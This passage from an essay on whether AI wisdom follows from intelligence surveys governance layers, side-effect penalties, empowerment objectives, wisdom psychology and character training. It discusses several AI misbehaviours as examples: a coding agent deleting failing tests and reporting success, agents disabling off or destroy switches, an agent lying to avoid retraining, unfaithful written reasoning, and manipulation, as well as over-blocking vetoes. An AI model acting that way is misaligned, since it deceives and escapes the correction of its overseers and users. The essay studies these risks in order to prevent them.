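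Chang's main evidence that competence can exist without governance is the patient who takes painkillers for a bad back. In his account, the strategy lacks a time horizon long enough to treat the pain as information, concern for the future self who will suffer the consequences, and caution about irreversible damage. The wiser course hurts more at first, because the patient has to endure the pain long enough to get a diagnosis. The coding agent makes the same mistake when it deletes the tests, because failing tests are how developers learn that something is wrong.

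The example shows that a very effective means can serve a bad objective. It is weaker evidence that the patient's problem is not a lack of intelligence. A doctor would see the danger because the doctor has medical knowledge that the patient lacks. If the patient knows that the pills are masking an injury and takes them anyway, poor governance is a better explanation, but Chang doesn't say whether the patient knows.

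### From a request to an action

The layer's three settings are the temporal horizon, the relational boundary (whose interests count) and the point beyond which losses are irreversible. Chang wants all three because each is dangerous alone. A system with only a long horizon can sacrifice other people. One that only considers others' interests can stumble into irreversible losses, and one that only avoids such losses can become paralysed or self-protective.

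Chang's requirement that these settings be "nondegenerate" lets a system disregard one of them only after recording and justifying the decision. Taken literally, this is weak. The recommender with an effective horizon of 100 days is well above zero, and its operators could write down a reason for that horizon, yet it still chooses the outrage feed. Chang also wants the horizon to cover the period over which the real effects unfold. That would rule out the recommender's 100-day horizon, provided that someone knows how long the period is.

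Four components do the work. Chang doesn't follow the coding agent through them, but his description implies roughly this sequence when a developer tells it to clean up the repository:

1. **The Structural Utility Transform** rewrites the objective. "Remove as many files as possible" might become "remove files that nobody needs, without making the software less reliable for the people who maintain or use it".
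2. **The Moral Admissibility Interface** looks for deception, coercion, excluded parties, unaccountable power and the loss of anyone's ability to challenge the result later. Deleting the tests and reporting success is misleading, and it removes what other developers would use to challenge the report.
3. **The Arbitration and Escalation Controller** deals with conflicts and missing evidence. It can pass on the revised objective, choose a reversible holding action, escalate the case or refuse. If the agent can't tell whether anyone still uses an old test folder, it could move the folder to an archive and ask the developer.
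4. **The Value Revision Channel** lets people change the rules and thresholds in the other three components. After a near miss, they might require approval for any change to test files. The channel also protects some rules from revision, as the ropes protected Odysseus. A developer who wants to drop the new rule at midnight before a release, because the tests keep failing, is a good example of someone it should resist.

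Chang writes the first step as

$$U' = T_{\text{wisdom}}(U;\, H, R, I),$$

where $U$ is the original objective, $U'$ is the revised one, and $H$, $R$ and $I$ stand for horizon, relational boundary and irreversibility. He doesn't define $T_{\text{wisdom}}$, so some invented numbers will have to show what it might do. Suppose $U$ awards one point for each file removed. Removing 40 junk files and 10 test files scores 50, and removing only the junk scores 40. Without the tests, bugs over the next year will cost the developer the equivalent of 8 points. Counting this cost lowers the first plan to 42, so it still wins. The same bugs will cost the software's users another 6 points. Counting them too lowers the plan to 36, and the agent now does better to keep the tests. If the test files have no other copy, the irreversibility setting might rule out deleting them whatever the score.

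### Six checks and no total

The components produce six separate assessments, which Chang calls coordinates.

| Coordinate | What it covers | In the repository |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon adequacy | Effects over the period in which they really unfold, and records of past failures | Bugs that appear months later |
| Relational coverage | Everyone affected, including future people and non-users | Other developers and the software's users |
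| Irreversibility preservation | Losses that nobody can repair or compensate | Files with no other copy |
| Moral admissibility | Authorisation, proportion and the chance to contest the action | Whether anyone approved deleting tests |
| Value revision and binding | Who may change the layer's rules, and which rules stay fixed | The midnight request to drop a rule |
| Auditability | What legitimate overseers can inspect and attackers can't | A log of each deletion and the reason for it |

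Chang refuses to add these up, because a total would let a gain on one coordinate make up for a loss on another. Suppose each were a score from 0 to 1. A plan that scores 0.9 on five of them and 0 on irreversibility averages 0.75, so it beats a careful plan that scores 0.7 throughout. If every coordinate had to reach 0.5, the first plan would fail. Chang lets the controller rank plans, but only after each coordinate's thresholds and vetoes have been applied.

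Vetoes can also block harmless actions. If each of the six checks wrongly blocks 5% of harmless actions, and their errors are independent, the agent will stop for about 26% of them. A developer who has to approve a quarter of harmless edits may soon approve everything without looking.

### The surgeon and the whistleblower

A simpler layer might just forbid harm, or just require permission. Chang uses two cases to show why neither rule is enough.

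A surgeon's cut immediately and irreversibly harms tissue, but it may save the patient's life. A system that refused to cause any harm would not perform the surgery. Chang would have the layer check whether the patient gave informed consent, whether the cut is proportionate, how its irreversible effects compare with those of doing nothing, and whether anyone can contest the decision afterwards. The same checks would let a coding agent permanently delete the tests for a feature that no longer exists.

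In the whistleblower case, an employee discovers that an institution is defrauding the public, but superiors forbid disclosure. The people with formal authority are the wrongdoers, so a system that only checked for permission would help them. Chang proposes three conditions for legitimate authority: it must follow proper procedure, be accountable in substance, and show no signs of capture by wrongdoers.

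Suppose a manager tells the coding agent to delete some tests because they reveal a fault that the company is hiding from its customers. The order meets the first condition and fails the other two. But the agent can recognise this only if it finds out about the concealment, and then it needs someone to escalate to. If the same managers control the Value Revision Channel, they can rewrite the rules that would have stopped them. Rules fixed in advance help only if whoever fixed them foresaw this kind of order. An agent that is too quick to suspect capture will also disobey legitimate instructions. Chang concedes that legitimate governance is hard to identify in a captured institution, and that his three conditions do not resolve every case.

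### Who checks the layer

Chang acknowledges that he gives no formulas for the six coordinates and no empirical test, and he calls the architecture's effectiveness "a claim, not a demonstration". Later chapters of a book in preparation are supposed to supply the formulas, a "Wisdom Nondegeneracy Theorem" and results from adversarial testing.

Even with formulas, the layer would need a lot of intelligence. To see that deleting a test could hurt a hospital that installs the software two years from now, it has to predict who will use the software and how it will fail. A layer much less capable than the optimiser will miss such effects, but an equally capable one looks like intelligence applied to a different task, which is close to what defenders of the intelligence-completeness thesis proposed.

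Chang accepts that wisdom and intelligence may share the same computation, and insists only that the design treat them as separate commitments. This is reasonable, just as an audit is useful even if the auditor and the company's accountant had the same training, because the auditor has a different task. But Chang's position limits what the separate layer adds. Designers can require the system to ask who will be affected, but how well it answers will depend on its intelligence.

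The layer's settings can also be wrong. Designers who leave users out of the objective may leave them out of the relational boundary as well. A second layer to check the first would have its own settings, which would need a third layer to check them, and so on. Chang stops this regress by giving people final authority to revise the settings through the Value Revision Channel, but those people can also be wrong.

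An imperfect layer can still be useful. If 10% of objectives are badly flawed and the layer misses a fifth of those, only 2% of all objectives are badly flawed and get through. But the same team may write both the objectives and the layer, with the same blind spots in each, and then the layer could miss most of the flaws that occur. Revision is also least useful where the stakes are highest, because people often learn that a threshold was wrong from the damage it allowed, which may be irreversible.

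Engineers have begun to build simpler checks of this kind. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that an agent may take reversible actions on its own, within a budget, but must wait for review before making a payment or deleting a record. A governance body classifies the actions in a versioned table. The regress therefore ends with a committee here too, though this one leaves a written record of its decisions.

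*L3M* (2026), which describes software for running AI agents, goes further for files. Before a tool overwrites a file, the software saves the old contents in the version-control system Git. It also determines how reversible each tool is from what the tool can do, and won't start if a tool is labeled as more reversible than it is. In a setup like this, someone who noticed that the tests were gone could undo the coding agent's edits, even if nothing in the system understood why tests matter.

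Actions outside the file system are much harder to undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, calls rollback the rarest capability it examined, and finds that undoing external effects such as payments is rarer still. Chang's irreversibility check requires evidence of what the system can undo, and he admits that some systems may be unable to supply it.

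### Putting a price on lost options

Researchers had already given irreversibility a mathematical form. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from two cases. An agent hurrying across a room could break a vase that it might easily have walked around, and an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. A ban on irreversible actions would prevent the omelette, so they subtract a penalty from the reward instead:

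$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state that the agent's action leads to, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state that would otherwise have come about. The function $d$ measures the difference between the two states, and $\beta$ weights that difference. With a suitable $\beta$, the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by walking through the vase but not the reward for the omelette.

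The choice of baseline matters a great deal. If the agent compares the world with how it was at the start, it has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In one experiment, an agent with this baseline took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. If the agent compares the world with one in which it never acted, it may rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect the reward and put the vase back to be smashed. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both results by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step, then projecting both outcomes forward. This method fails when doing nothing is itself disastrous. A car on a winding road crashes if its driver does nothing, and the crash would spill any coffee inside, so an agent at the wheel would receive no penalty for spilling it.

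For $d$ they propose relative reachability, the average loss of access to all possible states:

$$d_{RR}(s;\, s') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \max\{0,\; R(s';\, x) - R(s;\, x)\}.$$

Here $s$ is the state the agent has reached, $s'$ is the baseline, and the sum runs over all $N$ possible states $x$. $R(s; x)$ is how easily the agent can get from $s$ to $x$, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1. The measure protects the agent's access to possible states of the world and treats access to each state as equally worth keeping.

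That assumption works badly for a repository. Suppose a project has nine junk files and one file of tests, and the agent can delete any of them but can't recreate them. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible combinations of surviving files. The first deletion puts half of these out of reach, so $d_{RR}$ is 1/2 whether the file is junk or the tests. The second deletion adds 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on. If the agent has already deleted the nine junk files, deleting the tests adds only 1/1,024. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. They also note that the exact calculation is impractical beyond gridworlds, the small boards of squares on which they ran their experiments.

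Krakovna's later work, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), rewards an agent for remaining able to do other things afterwards. *Be Considerate* (2021) restates the simplest version. While the current task continues, the extra reward for reaching state $s'$ is

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s') = \beta(1-\gamma)\sum_i F(i)\,V_i^{*}(s'),$$

where $F(i)$ is the probability that task $i$ comes next and $V_i^{*}(s')$ is how well the agent could do it from $s'$. If many likely tasks need the tests and hardly any need the junk, deleting the tests now costs far more. Someone has to choose the probabilities, though, and the 2020 paper leaves that open. As *Be Considerate* explains, the reward also depends on the agent's own ability to complete the tasks. A coding agent that hid the tests in a folder only it could open would lose nothing.

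Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, found that the other goals don't have to be well chosen. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

$R$ is the reward for the task. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most the agent could earn under auxiliary reward $i$ after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The fraction is the size of the change relative to what the agent could already achieve. Designers can treat $\lambda$ as a measure of how wrong they think $R$ might be. In the experiments, five randomly generated auxiliary rewards were enough to produce cautious behaviour. This is encouraging for Chang because it suggests that a fairly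 simple rule can limit the damage from a bad objective even if the rule doesn't contain the right one.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, with hazards such as a crate that could get stuck in a corner and a person in the agent's path. An ordinary learning agent failed three of the tests. An agent using the new penalty passed all five, but it had a perfect model of its world. A version without a model disabled its off switch, because it compared outcomes only one step ahead. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is one point for each step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250 points, and waiting a step first is worth 249, so the penalty reflects a change of only 1, even though staying on is worth 250 points more than being off. Planning further ahead fixes this, but it requires the agent to predict well.

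Setting $\lambda$ is difficult too. In the tests where reaching the goal ended the episode, finishing removed all of the agent's ability to earn auxiliary rewards. The fraction was then 1 and the net reward was $1 - \lambda$, so with $\lambda$ above 1 the agent never finished. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a cautious value and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. The penalty also applies to increases in the agent's ability to earn auxiliary rewards, which discourages it from avoiding shutdown but can also discourage beneficial changes. Other people's losses count only if they affect what the agent could achieve, so harm to the recommender's non-users might not count at all.

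### Protecting people's options

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, make this complaint about both reachability and attainable utility: they measure options from the agent's point of view. Their alternative measures what people can do. For a person $h$ in state $s$, let $C_h^{g}(s)$ be the chance that $h$ would attain goal $g$, discounted for delay. That person's power, and the combined power of everyone, are

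$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h^{g}(s)^{\zeta}, \qquad P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}.$$

Someone certain to attain whichever of eight goals they choose has 3 bits of power. Setting $\zeta$ above 1 favours goals that people can attain reliably, and a larger $\xi$ gives more protection to the least powerful. With $\xi = 3$, taking one person's only bit is a net loss even if seven others who also had one bit each become all-powerful. The AI system tries to keep $P$ high over time. In effect, the objective covers all three of Chang's axes, since it includes the future, everyone in the model and the value of options that people could lose for good.

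It can also make a system check before acting. Heitzig and Potham consider someone who gives the wrong command 10% of the time, with a discount factor of 0.99. By their formula, the person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.89 if the system obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two. So a coding agent in that position would ask once before deleting the tests. It would ask because the developer might have given the wrong command, whereas the agent in the off-switch game asks because it is unsure what she wants. Learning more about her goals would therefore not remove the coding agent's reason to ask.

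The approach depends on accurate models of the world and of human behaviour, and Heitzig and Potham warn that a system might come to rely on convenient but false ones. It also requires someone to decide who counts as human. Heitzig and Potham have not yet tested the approach empirically, and their analysis predicts some worrying behaviour. The system might mislead people about one another's intentions if false beliefs helped them attain more of their goals. It would usually leave a pause button working but would probably disable a button that destroys it, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. Heitzig and Potham are not sure that such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase human power as the objective measures it. But if the measure is wrong, people may need the destroy button to correct it.

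## Training wisdom as a skill or as character

Heitzig and Potham's system would protect people only as well as the formula in its objective does, and Chang's wisdom layer depends on thresholds that somebody has to set. Another option is to train the system to notice when a rule or a measure doesn't fit the case. People who favour this option think a capable system can learn wisdom, as a capable doctor learns when to ask for a second opinion. They don't expect wisdom to arrive by itself as systems become more capable, so they reject the intelligence-completeness thesis, but they also don't think wisdom needs a separate component.

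Approaches to training wisdom differ over what the system has to learn. In some, wisdom is a skill, a set of methods for managing one's own reasoning, while in others it is a character, which includes what the system cares about and what it will refuse to do.

### Managing one's own reasoning

The most detailed account of the skill comes from Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, in *Imagining and building wise machines*, an opinion article that the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published in 2026. Melanie Mitchell is one of its authors. They start from what wisdom is for. If every problem had a correct answer, and the information needed to find it were always available, people would only have to calculate well. Wisdom helps with "intractable" problems, which analytic techniques such as optimisation can't solve. A problem can be intractable for several reasons:

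- It involves values that conflict and have no common scale.
- The decision will change what the person wants.
- Nobody can list the possible outcomes or assign probabilities to them.
- Tiny differences at the start have large effects later, or the process itself keeps changing.
- The situation is far outside anything the person has experienced.
- Finding the best answer would take more computation than anyone has.

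The recommender with two feeds has none of these difficulties, because its rewards, its discount factor and the day the user will quit are all known.

People cope with intractable problems with what Johnson and colleagues call object-level strategies, each of which suggests a solution. Some are rules of thumb, such as "avoid the worst case". Others are narratives about how a situation arose and how it will probably unfold, or formal procedures such as a medical risk score. These strategies often conflict, as proverbs do. A wise person therefore also needs metacognition, the ability to monitor and steer one's own reasoning, to find the information a strategy requires, choose between conflicting strategies, and check that the result makes sense.

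One example from Johnson and colleagues is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist with a puzzling patient. She realises that she doesn't understand the symptoms, so her usual strategies may not apply. She consults a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better, considers whether anything unusual about the patient limits the value of the colleague's expertise, and then accepts his view. Johnson and colleagues call these steps intellectual humility, perspective seeking, context adaptability and epistemic deference. They add the skills of imagining different ways a situation could develop and balancing the interests of people who disagree.

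Johnson and colleagues group all six under the name "perspectival metacognition", which is for problems where several viewpoints are each partly right. Someone checking a sum also monitors their own reasoning, but they have a right answer to check against. Johnson and colleagues think current AI systems are weakest at perspectival metacognition.

If a developer told a coding agent with these skills to clean up a repository, the agent would notice that it didn't know why a folder of tests existed, think of ways that deleting the folder could go wrong, and ask somebody who used it. It would also treat a student's abandoned project differently from software that runs in a hospital.

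But all six skills could serve a confidence trickster. A good one knows the limits of his information, plans for different reactions and sees the situation from his victim's point of view. Johnson and colleagues accept that metacognition is only part of wisdom and that most psychological models also include concern for others. They suggest the two might go together because, when people deal with each other repeatedly or have reputations to protect, serving the common good is often the most effective course even for someone self-interested. This is a version of the instrumental argument, and it likewise gives no reason to protect people who can't retaliate.

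### Whether clever people are wiser

Psychologists have tested many people for both intelligence and wisdom. In the Berlin wisdom paradigm, a participant thinks aloud about a dilemma, such as what to consider when a 15-year-old girl wants to get married right away. Trained raters then score the answer for knowledge of life, attention to context, tolerance of different values and handling of uncertainty. In other tests, people report how wisely they usually think and behave.

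Dong, Weststrate and Fournier (2023), in *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research*, combined the results of such studies. Wisdom had a correlation of 0.15 with intelligence on tasks scored by raters, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.22 for the Berlin paradigm alone. Self-reported wisdom had no significant relationship with intelligence.

To make the correlations easier to interpret, the table shows how often the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people would also get the higher score, assuming both scores follow a joint bell curve. The table includes patience. In a 2008 meta-analysis of 24 studies, Noah Shamosh and Jeremy Gray found that more intelligent people were less inclined to choose a small reward now over a larger one later.

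| Relationship | Correlation | More intelligent person scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and rated wisdom, all tasks | 0.15 | 55% |
| Intelligence and the Berlin paradigm | 0.22 | 57% |
| Knowledge-based ("crystallized") intelligence and wisdom | 0.21 | 57% |
| Reasoning on unfamiliar problems ("fluid" intelligence) and wisdom | 0.07 | 52% |
| Intelligence and patience | 0.23 | 57% |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so intelligence helps, but not by much. Unreliable tests lower correlations, so the true relationships are probably somewhat stronger than measured. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* (Glück and Weststrate, 2022) also warns that findings depend considerably on how researchers define and measure wisdom. Even so, the results count against any simple claim that intelligent people are wise.

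Averages could hide a pattern in which intelligence is necessary for wisdom but not sufficient. *Intelligence and wisdom* (2022) reports evidence of this pattern in 318 adolescents and adults. Those with high crystallized intelligence could be wise or unwise, but very few of those with low crystallized intelligence were wise. In a summary for general readers, Dong, Weststrate and Fournier add that wisdom seems to require only average intelligence, and that more makes no further difference. If that also held for machines, developers could get most of the benefit of intelligence for wisdom early, then see wisdom level off while capability kept rising.

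Intelligence is also a poor predictor of whether people care about others. *Character strengths and fluid intelligence* covers 24 strengths, including kindness and fairness, but only love of learning had a substantial relationship with fluid intelligence in all four samples. Wisdom scores may also reveal little about concern for others. In *How to measure wisdom*, scores on the Berlin paradigm had a correlation of −0.01 with empathy.

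The best human evidence for the thesis concerns cooperation. Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos (2019) grouped people by higher or lower intelligence scores and had them play the same games repeatedly. In games where a quick gain led to a long-run loss, the more intelligent groups learned to cooperate much more. Agreeable and conscientious people also cooperated more, but that effect faded.

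Work by the psychologist Keith Stanovich points the other way. He and Richard West asked American students whether to ban a car that was much more likely than others to kill people in a crash. Roughly three quarters wanted to ban a German car of this kind from American roads, but only about half thought that Germany should ban an equally dangerous American one. Students with higher cognitive ability showed about as much of this bias as the others. Stanovich argues that ability helps people correct a biased first reaction once they realise they need to, but does much less to help them notice the need. This fits the view that wisdom is a separate habit that intelligent people can learn.

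### What carries over to machines

The human correlations don't carry over to AI systems, because they come from comparing people with one another, and people differ far less in ability than AI systems do. People also share drives, bodies and childhoods that machines lack. A weak correlation among humans is therefore compatible with a strong correlation, or none, among machines.

The finding about patience is particularly hard to apply to machines. Psychologists don't know exactly why more intelligent people are more patient, but nobody sets how much those people value future rewards, whereas developers do set this for a recommender system. The finding about cooperation transfers better, because a machine could also learn that exploiting a partner is against its interests as long as the partner can punish it.

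The most important lesson is that tests of wisdom may not predict wise behaviour. The Berlin paradigm measures the advice people give, and Dong and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether intelligent people act as wisely when they face such dilemmas themselves. Language models have read a great deal of advice and should be good at producing it. A high score would show that a model can recognise a wise answer, but a coding agent that gives excellent advice about software tests might still delete them.

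Johnson and colleagues are unsure how similar machine wisdom would be to human wisdom. Much of human metacognition saves mental effort, and it might be rational for a machine with plenty of computing power to deliberate for far longer. People also rely on colleagues and institutions for much of their thinking, more than AI systems do. But computing power costs money, and rules of thumb are useful to any person or machine that lacks information.

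### Rewarding reasons as well as answers

Developers usually train a model by scoring its outputs. Johnson and colleagues think this is a poor way to teach metacognition, because an answer can please a human judge for the wrong reasons. A system trained this way might often make the same decisions as a wise person but not reason wisely.

They propose two changes. Developers could first train a model to recognise which strategy a situation calls for, such as admitting ignorance, and then train it to carry out that strategy. Alternatively, developers could ask the model for both a strategy and an answer, and reward it only if both are right.

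Suppose a developer trains a coding agent on 100 requests to delete a file. It should go ahead with 20 and ask first about 80. An agent that always asks gets 80 right without any judgement. Now suppose the 80 cases divide equally among four reasons for asking: someone may still use the file, there is no other copy, the request is ambiguous, or the person making it lacks permission. If the agent also has to give the correct reason, an agent that always asks and always gives the same reason gets only 20 right.

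This makes bluffing harder, but the agent could still learn to give the correct reason while acting on something else. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested for this in 2025 by slipping hints about the answers into questions. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. Those models are now old, but the experiment shows that developers can't assume a model's written explanation describes how it reached its answer.

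Training may also not be enough. Johnson and colleagues suspect that evolution built human metacognition into the brain, whereas people learn most object-level strategies from experience. A squirrel can't learn to speak however much people talk to it, and language models may similarly have a basic design unsuited to reflection. They suggest adding checkpoints that stop a system if its confidence is too low, separate modules that audit its reasoning, debates between several systems, and offline periods for reviewing past decisions. An auditing module resembles Chang's layer, so there is no sharp distinction between training wisdom and installing it.

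To test the result, they would start with the social dilemmas psychologists give people. The dilemmas would need enough context for a sensible judgement, and new details because models may have read the originals. Raters would score the reasoning as well as the decision. Some dilemmas should be ones an AI agent might face, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request.

Johnson and colleagues report no results from a system trained in the way they describe. The nearest measurements are of confidence, which is much narrower than wisdom. In a 2025 paper, Trent Cash and colleagues had people and chatbots estimate their own scores on several tasks. A version of Google's Gemini recognised, on average, fewer than one of 20 hand-drawn sketches, but afterwards estimated that it had got about 14 right. Asking a model "could you be wrong?" sometimes helps. According to work that Johnson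 and colleagues cite, the question leads the model to bring up possible errors and biases. So the model already has some of the relevant knowledge but doesn't use it unless someone asks.

### Capable of philosophy and disposed to do it

Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), draws the same distinction for one part of wisdom, philosophy. He works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. By philosophy he mainly means working out how a familiar concept applies to an unfamiliar case. People have a fairly good grasp of honesty in everyday situations, for instance, but an AI system will meet situations no human has been in. Philosophers handle new cases by adjusting their general principles and their judgements about examples until the two fit together.

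Carlsmith calls the philosophy he wants "human-like" rather than "correct" because there may be no single correct way to extend a concept. In his example, people who share the same moral practices could extend them in different ways to decide whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. They may still care a great deal about which way an AI system chooses, because one of those ways is, in some sense, their own.

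An AI system would need two things:

- **Capability:** it has to be good at the sort of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection.
- **Disposition:** it has to actually do that sort of philosophy when it makes decisions.

Carlsmith expects the capability for wise reasoning to come by default, at least eventually, since a system that is better than humans at everything will be better at this too. He thinks disposition is the main challenge. On this view the thesis is about half right, because enough intelligence would make a system able to reason as a wise person would, but the system might not reason that way when it acts.

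Manipulation is his main example of a case where this could be disastrous. A very capable system will be able to predict how people will respond to almost anything it tells them, much better than an advertiser or a parent can. It will constantly have to decide which ways of influencing them are acceptable, and human practice offers little guidance for such an unequal relationship. The agent in the off-switch game deals with doubt by asking, but this system may know that it can get opposite answers by phrasing the question differently, so it has to decide what counts as manipulation before it can ask.

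Training the disposition is difficult because ethics provides little feedback. Developers can score a forecast once the outcome is known, and they can try out an argument for a system's safety when little is at stake. They have no comparable test to show that an ethical conclusion was right. People may come to agree on it, but they have agreed on bad conclusions before. Carlsmith recommends training on excellent examples of people applying a principle to a new case while making a real decision, rather than on academic papers. He would also have people judge reasoning they couldn't have produced themselves, and let systems reflect on their values in a contained setting to see where they end up.

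That last experiment matters because reflection can make a system worse. Carlsmith notes that an AI system might start out committed to honesty, decide on reflection that honesty is misguided or outweighed by other values, and begin deceiving people. Chang criticises agents that never question their goals, but freely questioning them could lead an agent to discard the good ones.

Carlsmith thinks AI philosophy can be imperfect. A system doesn't need subtle ethics to judge that killing everyone or lying about its motives is unacceptable, and people often get philosophical questions wrong without lasting damage. He suggests that developers first build systems that reliably avoid such obvious wrongs, then use them to help with the harder questions. Manipulation is an awkward exception, because those first systems may already be able to manipulate the people they are helping.

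### Character in place of rules

Anthropic has tried to train a disposition directly. In January 2026 it published a constitution, used in training its Claude models, that describes the values and behaviour it wants from them. Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules because rules can't cover every situation, though it grants that they are more predictable and make a model harder to manipulate. It also cares less about whether Claude can theorise about ethics than about how Claude handles decisions in practice, an ability close to what Aristotle meant by practical wisdom.

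Another reason Anthropic avoids narrow rules is that a model may learn more from a rule than its designers intended. Suppose they train it to recommend professional help whenever someone raises an emotional topic, even when this does the person no good. The model might conclude that it is the kind of system that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to, and behave that way in other situations.

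The constitution also sets limits on Claude's judgement. It absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties. It gives a very high priority to not undermining human oversight, above Claude's wider ethical judgement, because training is imperfect and might leave a model with bad values that it can't detect. Anthropic therefore combines a trained character with fixed limits, much as Chang's Value Revision Channel protects some rules from revision.

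Peli Grietzer's *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, February 2026) offers a theory of what such a character could be. Grietzer argues that rational people don't have final goals and that rational AI systems shouldn't either. In his view, people act within practices, such as mathematics, friendship or medicine. Each practice has its own standards for good actions, and good actions usually lead to more good actions. His main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao, who observes that good mathematics tends to generate more good mathematics. A mathematician tries to advance the subject by doing mathematics well, which Grietzer sums up as "promote x x-ingly".

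The formula excludes a lot of harmful shortcuts. A scientist whose goal was to spread as much truth as possible might use fraud, threats or bribery on behalf of a theory she was sure of. A scientist who promotes science scientifically submits her work to other scientists, who can find her mistakes. Grietzer regards virtues such as honesty and kindness as practices that apply everywhere, and he gives a rough decision rule for them. For honesty it could look like this:

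$$U(a) = f\big(x(a)\big) + g\big(\mathbb{E}[X \mid a]\big)$$

Here $x(a)$ is how honest action $a$ is, and $\mathbb{E}[X \mid a]$ is how much honesty the agent expects from its own future actions if it takes that action. Both $f$ and $g$ have an upper limit, and the limit on $g$ is lower.

Suppose $f$ scores an action from 0 to 10 and $g$ scores the future from 0 to 3. An agent learns that its developers plan to retrain it in a way that would make it less honest, and it could prevent this by lying to them. An agent that maximised its lifetime honesty would tell one lie to protect a thousand honest answers. Under Grietzer's rule, telling the truth scores 9 for the action and perhaps 0 for the future, while the lie scores 1 for the action and at most 3 for the future, so the agent tells the truth. The future can still decide between actions with closer scores. The agent would choose a slightly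 less candid reply that scores 8 for the action and 3 for the future over one that scores 9 and 1.

This is an attractive answer to the problem of goal-content integrity, in which an agent resists correction to protect its goals. But as Grietzer acknowledges in a note, the agent still has a utility function, even if an unusual one. A critic could call acting honestly and encouraging honesty the agent's final goals, so denying that rational agents have final goals is partly a choice of description. The useful part is the structure, which gives the agent's present conduct more weight than anything it could gain later by misconduct.

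Practices also have unclear boundaries. Grietzer asks whether an AI mathematician is still doing mathematics when it opens a programming tool, searches for papers or harvests the Earth for computing power. He thinks there are natural limits but admits they are hard to draw. Helping others has the same difficulty, since an AI marriage therapist might serve one couple superbly while harming everyone else. He answers that the therapist must also work kindly, honestly and peacefully. The safety of outsiders then depends mostly on those virtues.

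Training such an agent would work only if there were usually kind actions that also put the agent in a position to do more good later, and if it could become kinder and more effective at the same time. Grietzer gives the example of an engineering manager. Even if the most effective managers are ruthless, a nice one can keep improving without becoming less nice. In a job where that wasn't possible, rewards for effectiveness would gradually make the manager less kind.

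### When trained wisdom could fail

The orthogonality thesis may apply to wisdom as well as to intelligence. It clearly applies to the skill that Johnson and colleagues describe, unless concern for others is part of the definition. They reply that people with wise metacognition tend to cooperate more and care more about the common good, so wise machines might too. But those people already had human motives, which machines may lack. Johnson and colleagues also leave open whether someone could use wise AI for malicious ends.

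Character training faces a version of the same objection, since it works well for whatever character the developers choose. In *Open Character Training*, Sharan Maiya and colleagues (2025) gave three openly available language models a range of characters, including a deeply caring one and a malevolent one, with little or no effect on the models' general abilities. This is direct evidence that a model's capability and character can vary separately. The trained characters also held up better against hostile prompts than ones that came only from written instructions, which helps developers who want to train a good character.

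Grietzer's theory doesn't avoid this problem either. He hopes that self-sustaining practices will be stable targets for training, but he concedes that some bad conduct also spreads itself. For example, cruelty often leads to more cruelty, and an agent could promote cruelty by cruel means.

The essay "Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'", a runner-up in a competition on automating wisdom and philosophy, raises a different worry. People often think of wisdom as intuition, in which someone sees what to do but can't explain why. If AI systems gave advice like this, users would have to trust it without checking the argument. Igor Grossmann, one of Johnson's co-authors, has replied that people in most of the cultures he has studied associate wise decisions chiefly with deliberation. His reply addresses the definition of wisdom, but the hint experiments suggest that a system can write a deliberate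 argument that isn't its real reason.

Users could instead rely on a track record, but they would need to see about 300 independent decisions without a serious mistake to be 95% confident that a system makes one in fewer than 1% of cases. That is feasible for edits to a repository, but not for decisions about how to govern powerful AI or settle space, where Carlsmith fears that a wrong answer could become permanent.

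The remaining objection is that training produces imitation, which works on familiar dilemmas and fails on new ones. But imitation isn't always a bad start. Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just acts, at first without fully understanding why. A child who shares because her parents insist may later come to care about fairness. Whether a machine makes the same change depends on what training reinforces, and a model could keep producing the expected behaviour without acquiring the concern behind it.

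Developers can test whether an agent understands the reason for a habit by giving it a case where the habitual response is wrong. Suppose a coding agent has learned to ask before it deletes test files. While the developer is asleep, it finds that one of these files contains a live password and that the repository is public. An agent that had learned only to ask would leave the password exposed until morning. One that understood why it asks would take the file offline at once, keep a private copy and tell the developer what it had done. Such tests are worth running, but they cover only situations that their designers think of, and the most dangerous situations may be ones that nobody has thought of.

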